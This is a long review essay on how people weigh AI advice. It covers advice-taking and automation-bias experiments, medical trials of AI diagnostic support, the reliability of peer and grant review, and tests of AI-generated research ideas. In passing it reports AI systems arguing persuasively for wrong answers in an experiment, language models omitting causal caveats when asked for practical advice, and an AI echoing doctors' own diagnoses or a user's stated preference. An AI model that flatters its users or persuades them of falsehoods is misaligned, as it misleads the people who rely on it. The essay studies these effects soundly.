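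In the third experiment, each participant's final discussion with the AI was about a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The AI argued for the wrong answer. It had been right in all four earlier discussions for some participants and wrong in all four for others. Half of the participants had also learned the correct answer after each discussion.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
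|---|---|---|
| Participant learned the correct answers | 67% gave up their correct answer | 21% gave it up |
| Participant did not learn them | 38% gave it up | 48% gave it up |

With feedback, people quickly learned whom to trust, although a good record also made it easier for the AI to mislead them. Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Trust in the AI usually started high and fell only when people saw it fail.

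Jones and colleagues gave other participants a one-line hint from the AI instead of a discussion. Only 17% gave up their correct answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's view that people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it. In the earlier discussions without feedback, people accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With only a hint, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. So the AI's arguments helped people recognise true answers but also made false ones more convincing.

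In the last experiment, some participants had a human adviser with the same instructions. Across all discussions, 83% of those with an AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 65% of those with a human. Most AI assistants aren't told to win an argument, so these figures are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. Still, they show that a firm prior opinion protects people less against an adviser who argues than against one who only gives a number.

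### Automation bias

Research on automation began with the worry that people would stop paying attention. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching instruments. They used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking. With Mark Burdick, they tested for it in a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. Those who had only the gauges, which were always correct, monitored them better.

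Participants with the computer made errors of omission, missing events because the computer had not flagged them, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even when the gauges contradicted them. Experiments on advice-taking can detect only errors of commission, because the adviser always gives an opinion. A researcher who asks an AI for five promising directions could make an error of commission by adopting a bad direction from the list, or an error of omission by never considering a good one because the AI left it out.

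Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both errors by how people divide their attention (*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, 2010). Someone who checks a reliable machine almost never finds anything wrong, so she turns to other tasks when they compete for her attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises their finding that people skip checks most when their mental load is high. On this account, a machine's remaining errors can become more dangerous as the machine improves. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are as prone to automation bias as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

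The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern from aviation to general-purpose AI. The largest recent experiment on the effort of checking, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had less dramatic results than that concern might suggest. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the mistakes. Each participant compared a table from a report with the AI's figure and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to find and enter the right number whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

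Those who had this extra work rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or right, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more accepting in general, which is harmful only if the machine is wrong often enough.

The type of mistake mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of mistakes they could see only by understanding the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than enthusiasts did. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

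There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker outside the laboratory. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI systems for data analysis, many of which explain their recommendations. The studies contradicted one another about whether people defer too readily. When Ziadeh and Knoche sorted them by participant and task, automation bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts. One explanation is that knowledge protects people mainly by making it easier to check the advice. An expert can often see what to do from the raw data, but she loses that advantage if she is too busy to look or the question is outside her field.

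### Why both mistakes can be common

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both mistakes in the same task. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, which showed all the identifying features, the team looked at cases where an AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

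Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of all these disagreements, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups kept a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation in about 45% of all disagreements. Since the AI was right in roughly half of them, people must have rejected most of its good advice. When it was wrong, about 18% of the public and 8% of cadets followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI.

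The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they rejected good advice just as often. Their training may explain the difference, but the public was tested three years earlier, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%). Similarly, experience made Logg's national security professionals slower to accept an algorithm that would have helped them.

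Much of the difference between the two literatures comes from whether people form their own view before seeing the advice. In the aircraft task and the judge-advisor experiments, participants committed to an answer before they heard any advice, and they usually stayed close to that answer. Beck's participants saw the machine's answer first and only had to accept or reject it. This comparison is rough, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

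A machine's bad record protects people only if they can see its mistakes. Dietvorst's participants saw the model make mistakes and turned against it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants began with three wrong figures in a row and half with three correct ones. Nobody told them which figures were wrong, and the two groups did equally well on the rest of the task.

A fluent explanation can hide mistakes that a bare answer would reveal. Okumura gave four leading language models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. The models pointed this out in at least 92% of their answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 18% or fewer when asked for practical advice. After a brief prompt to reconsider the causal relationships, they gave the warning again in 71% to 100% of answers. A person who asks only what to do next will therefore often get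 a confident recommendation without the reservations the same model would express if asked.

The evidence on stakes is the weakest. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully or make them more reluctant to trust a machine at all. Beck's bonus of 75 pence for the top tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, but a sum that small does not show how people would behave with three months of work at risk.

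### What a researcher might do with direction A

Applying these results to research directions is an inference, because the experiments gave people questions with known answers, and most participants spent seconds or minutes on each one.

The researcher already prefers B, so she resembles a participant in a judge-advisor experiment. If the AI proposes A in a sentence or two, she is more likely to err by dismissing it than by accepting it. The choice also depends on her skills and equipment, and people tend to resist AI when they think a decision has to suit the individual. A student who asks an AI what to work on before she has any ideas of her own is more like someone checking a figure already on the screen, and she is probably more likely to accept the AI's suggestion.

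The wish to save effort could lead the researcher to follow the AI's advice too little or too much. Accepting the machine's answer was the easy option for Beck's participants, but the easy option for her is to carry on with B, and she might never read the papers that the AI cites. If she has already decided to consider A seriously, though, a proper check could take weeks, and she may be tempted to accept the AI's summary of the evidence instead. She knows A's field only slightly, so she would probably notice a wrong number in that summary more easily than a mistake about how the field works.

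She will see some of the AI's errors but not the most important ones. If it invents a reference or misunderstands her equipment, she may lose confidence in the whole proposal, as Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the model, even though its main idea could still be good. If A is a poor direction, she might not find out for months. Until then, she is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback, and a long run of bad proposals may not make her more cautious about the next one.

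A long conversation could therefore undo her initial resistance. She might reject A on Monday as a one-line suggestion and accept it on Thursday after an hour's discussion, though the evidence for it had not changed. An ordinary assistant might just as easily notice that she prefers B and start arguing for B. The discussions in Jones's experiments lasted five minutes or less, and the answers could be checked. Nobody has yet measured how much an hour with an AI changes a scientist's mind about what to study, or whether the change is usually for the better.

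## What has medicine learned from giving experts AI advice?

Medicine has much better evidence than science on what experts do with AI advice about their own work. Its trials use practising doctors and cases with a known diagnosis, so researchers can count both the bad advice doctors accept and the good advice they reject. In some trials, doctors followed most of the bad advice, and in others they left much of the good advice unused. Much of the variation comes from differences in trial design and in what each team counted.

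### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the team had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
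|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The team acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that it had not tested the radiologists without AI. If correct suggestions raised the scores in the first column, the gap between the columns overstates the harm. The radiologists did not simply copy the AI, since they rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. The AI was right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. The inexperienced group was right on about 62%, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced group averaged about 71%, so their own judgement added almost nothing to the AI's accuracy.

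An AI can also mislead by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked mammogram readers' eye movements. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Written advice from a language model did less damage in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9%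 for the others, and the difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

The figures from pathology are much lower. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. The team counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29, so the AI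 did slightly more harm than good at that threshold. Yet their estimates moved closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds.

The gap between the 7% and the 80% is larger than the difference in behaviour, because the two figures are shares of different things. Dratsch's 80% is a share of the cases with wrong advice, while Rosbach's 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If, for example, the experts had started with a right answer and then seen wrong advice in 100 of the 560 assessments, the 38 reversals would be 38% of the cases in which a reversal was possible.

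Doctors would also have made some of these mistakes without any advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a diagnostic assistant helped them in some of these, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 39% of the time, because the same cases misled both doctor and machine. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. A study without this comparison would have blamed the AI for all 56%. (One of the authors works for the company that makes the assistant, which also improved the doctors' accuracy.)

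The procedures differed as well. Rosbach's experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and gave the AI's slightly less weight than their own. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start of each case, and had first been shown ten correct suggestions in a row. Dratsch's team also chose which suggestions would be wrong, whereas the errors in Rosbach's study were the AI's own. No group in Rosbach's study repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may have occurred because people are often inconsistent when they judge the same image twice.

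### When the AI is the better judge

The best-known trial of doctors and language models is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by the rest, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

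Later trials found larger gains. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

In *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. Under their instructions, the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own (AI as first opinion). The other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers (AI as second opinion).

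| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI as first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the better result because they used Goh's cases and marking scheme, and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But the trials had different doctors, and only 8% of Everett's had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. The 75% is also the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, so a second look at the case may account for part of their improvement.

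The order made no reliable difference to the total score, although the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. This counts against the common advice to make up your own mind before consulting a machine. A likely reason is that GPT-4 was more accurate than the doctors on these cases, so anything that made them rely on it more would have raised their scores. Seeing the AI's analysis first could lower scores on cases the AI gets wrong, as happened with Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion first and did badly.

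The second opinions were also less independent than they looked, because the AI often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to disregard those answers, in a sample of 58 cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

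### Why the pair rarely beats the AI alone

The pattern in these trials is common outside medicine too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that, in the same review, combining the two improved results where people had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better.

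A doctor who overrules a better AI at random loses accuracy, as the researcher did in the earlier example. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 75%, their errors are unrelated, and each case has two possible answers. If she overrules the AI in a random third of their disagreements, their combined accuracy is 85%. To beat the AI's 90%, she has to be right in more than half of the cases in which she overrules it, which takes more than being a good doctor in general.

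Shared errors make this harder. A doctor cannot correct an AI's mistake if she would have made the same one herself, as the doctors in Cusacovich's study did in 39% of the cases that the assistant got wrong. An AI that drifts towards the doctor's opinion also becomes less able to correct her mistakes. Everett and colleagues found that the AI helped most with the cases the doctors had handled worst. It raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of the second-opinion cases and lowered them in 8%.

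Some people conclude that the doctor should step aside. In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that autonomous AI may soon give better care in some areas than doctors who use AI. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. Most of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, and that work is a large part of a doctor's job. A few recent studies have also found that doctors do as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features.

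Their argument has nonetheless become stronger since these trials, because later models are much better at diagnosis than GPT-4. The essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians who worked through 302 of those cases did so in 16%. If the gap is that wide, a doctor who overrules the AI as often as Goh's physicians apparently did will introduce more errors than she corrects.

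### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

If doctors could tell from an AI's reasons when it was wrong, they would know when to overrule it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 radiologists and 20 cases that included scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

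Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats made no reliable difference. The list of possible diagnoses was the most misleading format. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should remind people that the first answer is uncertain.

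Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from GPT-4 giving better advice, and less from radiologists checking it better. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, 80% of its diagnoses were correct, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, roughly the same as those who saw a diagnosis with no reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, although it kept one in a statistical model that adjusted for correctness.

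A consistent slant in an AI's advice is harder to notice, because each answer can look reasonable. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from deliberately biased models. Bokov and colleagues report that the biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. They also cite Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. A doctor who reads one explanation at a time is badly placed to detect a slant, because that requires comparing many answers with the truth.

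### Results in working clinics

The strongest evidence that AI advice can help patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Radiologists screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer, either with AI support or in the usual way, with two radiologists reading every mammogram. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, counting those that came to light before the next screening round as missed. False alarms did not increase, as 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

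Wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists in the laboratory, but MASAI, the Swedish trial, still had a good result because the AI was accurate enough for its help to outweigh its mistakes. Dratsch's team measured how vulnerable radiologists are to wrong advice by making 30% of the test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a screening programme would tolerate. MASAI measured the net effect of advice that was mostly right.

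A language model had much less effect in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics with 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care after a three-year diploma. For about half of the officers, the model checked their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert if something looked incorrect or harmful. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. Adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

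The officers did not follow the alerts very closely. Experts who reviewed 1,000 alerts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. The officers followed it completely in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Under-reliance probably weakened the AI's effect, though it may not be the main reason the effect was weak. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The officers with the AI did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

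### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The most frequently cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that marked suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A later study found that the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using such software routinely.

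van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the first real-world documentation that AI erodes clinical skill. The essay in *JAMA* also treats the loss as established. Sánchez is more cautious and classes the result as a signal that needs further testing, because a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for instance, or the doctors may have been busier. Nor does the study establish how long any loss would last. The idea is plausible, since people get worse at many things they stop practising, but one study of this kind cannot show that it happened here.

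Beginners who rely on AI may never develop some skills in the first place. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, call this "never-skilling" and distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of an ability that someone once had. For example, a medical student who always asks a language model for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell heart disease from lung disease. A study that compares doctors' skills before and after they start using AI would not detect this, because the student has no earlier skill to compare against.

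### What carries over to research

Like these doctors, the researcher who must choose between directions A and B is an expert with limited time and a fluent adviser who disagrees with her. The trials suggest that expertise alone may not protect her from a bad proposal, and that access to a good adviser may not be enough for her to benefit from it. Everett's result about order probably applies to her too. If she tells the AI that she prefers B and then asks for its opinion, its support for B is weaker evidence than the same answer to a neutral question. If it proposes A after she has said that she prefers B, she has somewhat more reason to take A seriously.

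The comparison is much weaker as a guide to how far she should defer. The Swedish trial needed over 100,000 women to establish a difference of 1.4 cancers per 1,000, which was possible because the women had similar examinations and their cancers eventually came to light. A scientist may choose only a few dozen research directions in her career, and they differ from one another far more than mammograms do. If she let an AI choose them all and her own research taste declined, she would have no measure of the decline comparable to the detection rate that fell from 28% to 22%.

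Measured error rates can also mislead when conditions change. Sánchez describes an AI that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on other patients, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers found the problem because they could check which patients developed sepsis. If an AI's choices of experiments became similarly unreliable in a new field, years might pass before anyone noticed.

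Other doctors had marked GPT-4's answers against an agreed scheme, so Goh's physicians could learn that they had made too little use of it. Judges could mark an AI's choice between research directions A and B in the same way only if they could tell which was better before anyone had tried either.

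## Can experts tell a good research direction before the work is done?

If the researcher checks the AI's case for A by reading and thinking about it, her check is only as good as her judgement. Experts judge unfinished research whenever they review grant proposals, and several groups have measured how well they do. Experts can fail by disagreeing with one another, or by agreeing and being wrong about how the work will turn out. Disagreement is easier to measure because it takes only a second opinion, while measuring error means waiting for results.

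### When two committees read the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. In 2014 two of its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, according to their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers. A different committee would therefore have changed about half of the conference's programme.

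*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat in which each of 882 papers went to two committees that did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%, and the second committee would have rejected 77% of the first one's choices. The committees agreed clearly more often than chance would predict, but they were much less consistent about which papers were the best. The first set of committees picked 29 papers for special prominence and the second picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

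The organisers later showed the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. These people called the paper borderline in 48% of their replies, stood by their own decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. Some disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

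Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores came from views that other reviewers did not share. Knowing the work better doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

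These reviewers all had finished papers with results to read, and people agree less when they have only an idea. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), experts in one experiment agreed on 56% of their rankings of ideas, compared with 66% and 72% for complete papers at two conferences. Guessing would give about 50%.

### How closely grant reviewers agree

A grant proposal is a better match for direction A than a finished paper, because most of the work is still to be done. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the applications. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review, and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an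 application typically received. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, the opposite of what the team had expected. Specialists may notice difficulties that informed people judge differently, or funders may send them the hardest applications. One opinion from a specialist in A's field would therefore settle less than the researcher might hope.

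Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality. In a presentation on this research, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A researcher and an AI that agree after an hour's conversation may likewise have only settled on a shared opinion.

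The NIH applications were unusually similar in quality, though, and the agency had eventually funded all of them, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who cannot rank 25 good proposals may still be able to tell a good one from a bad one. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* partly supports this. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is due to chance, since two reviewers who each approve very few applications will often both reject the same one.

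By contrast, reviewers of the European Union's Marie Curie research grants agreed closely even before they met, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. This may be because the proposals were generally strong and scored highly. When all the scores are near the top of the scale, they are close together whether or not reviewers can rank the proposals. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores.

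### Whether high scores predict good results

Reliability limits how accurate a judgement can be. If a fraction r of the variation in scores comes from differences between the proposals and the rest is noise, the scores cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than √r. At the largest Norwegian funder, a single review had a reliability of 0.23, so its correlation with eventual success could be at most 0.48. High reliability does not guarantee accuracy, however. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

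Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.05 with later citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than the strongest ones.

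NIH grant scores have also been poor predictors of which funded projects lead to highly cited papers. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 funded projects whose scores were in the best 20%. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in the resulting papers' citations. In a random pairing of one project from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited project would have had the better score 54% of the time.

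Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that comparisons like these make reviewers look worse than they are. Both work for the part of the NIH that manages peer review, so they have an interest in the question, but their statistical point is sound. Nobody sees the results of unfunded proposals, and a correlation shrinks when only the top of the range remains. In their example, a screening test for pilots, the correlation between scores and success in training was 0.64 across all applicants but only 0.18 among the top 13%. NIH staff also negotiate changes to projects before funding them, so reviewers don't score exactly the work that scientists carry out. And citations are a poor measure of scientific value, since authors often cite whatever supports their argument.

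The low correlations therefore show that a score helps little in choosing among proposals that have already passed a first inspection, not that reviewers are useless. The researcher faces the same kind of choice. She could easily reject a proposal for a perpetual-motion machine, but she has found no flaw in A or B and has to rank them.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of choice more directly, without relying on citations. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers on language models and asked experts which had performed better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised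 the figure to 60%, but the team chose those experts by their answers to the same questions, so some of them may have just been lucky.

Individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, but this overstates their agreement because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time, so these experts shared few opinions, right or wrong. With 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such majorities could be as high as 63% or as low as 34%. The experts predicted only which method would score higher, which is a narrower question than which was worth three months.

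Shared mistakes are easier to see in a related problem from business. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes experts who predicted which of two product designds would do better in a trial with customers. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. Taking the majority view of 15 experts did not help, because they relied on the same conventional wisdom and made the same errors. The researcher would have the same trouble if she asked several colleagues from her own laboratory about B.

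### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

To compare forecasts with results for AI proposals, someone has to carry out the proposals, including those that look weak. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to do this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts and an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each produced research ideas about new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers who did not know each idea's source had rated the AI's ideas higher.

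The 43 researchers each chose topics they knew, and the team assigned them an idea at random from those topics. Twenty-four received an AI idea and 19 a human one, without knowing which. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the central method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. Each project received four or five reviews.

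| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas led on every measure before anyone had tried them and trailed on every measure afterwards. Their larger fall in scores is statistically significant on all four measures, but the final gap is less certain. None of the differences after execution is significant if one counts each project once, as one should. Several become significant if one counts all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

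Poor execution doesn't obviously explain it. Reviewers judged the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average rating. But the researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours versus 113), which may have hurt those projects somewhat.

The first scores were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the work was done was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 for AI ideas and 0.21 for human ideas, so the AI ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended, if anything, to score lower later. The groups had only 24 and 19 ideas, so each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. Noise in both sets of scores also pulls the correlations toward zero. If each set had a reliability of 0.5,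 even a perfect underlying correlation would be measured as 0.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how their ideas would perform. The reviewers' difficulty in foreseeing the fall is less likely to have changed. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with human researchers carrying out the ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a later project by Si and others in which software carried them out. Using those results to guide a search beat the project's baselines, although training a model to seek good results could make its ideas less varied. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics research with human work and found the AI 2.2 standard deviations behind on idea quality and 0.9 behind on execution.

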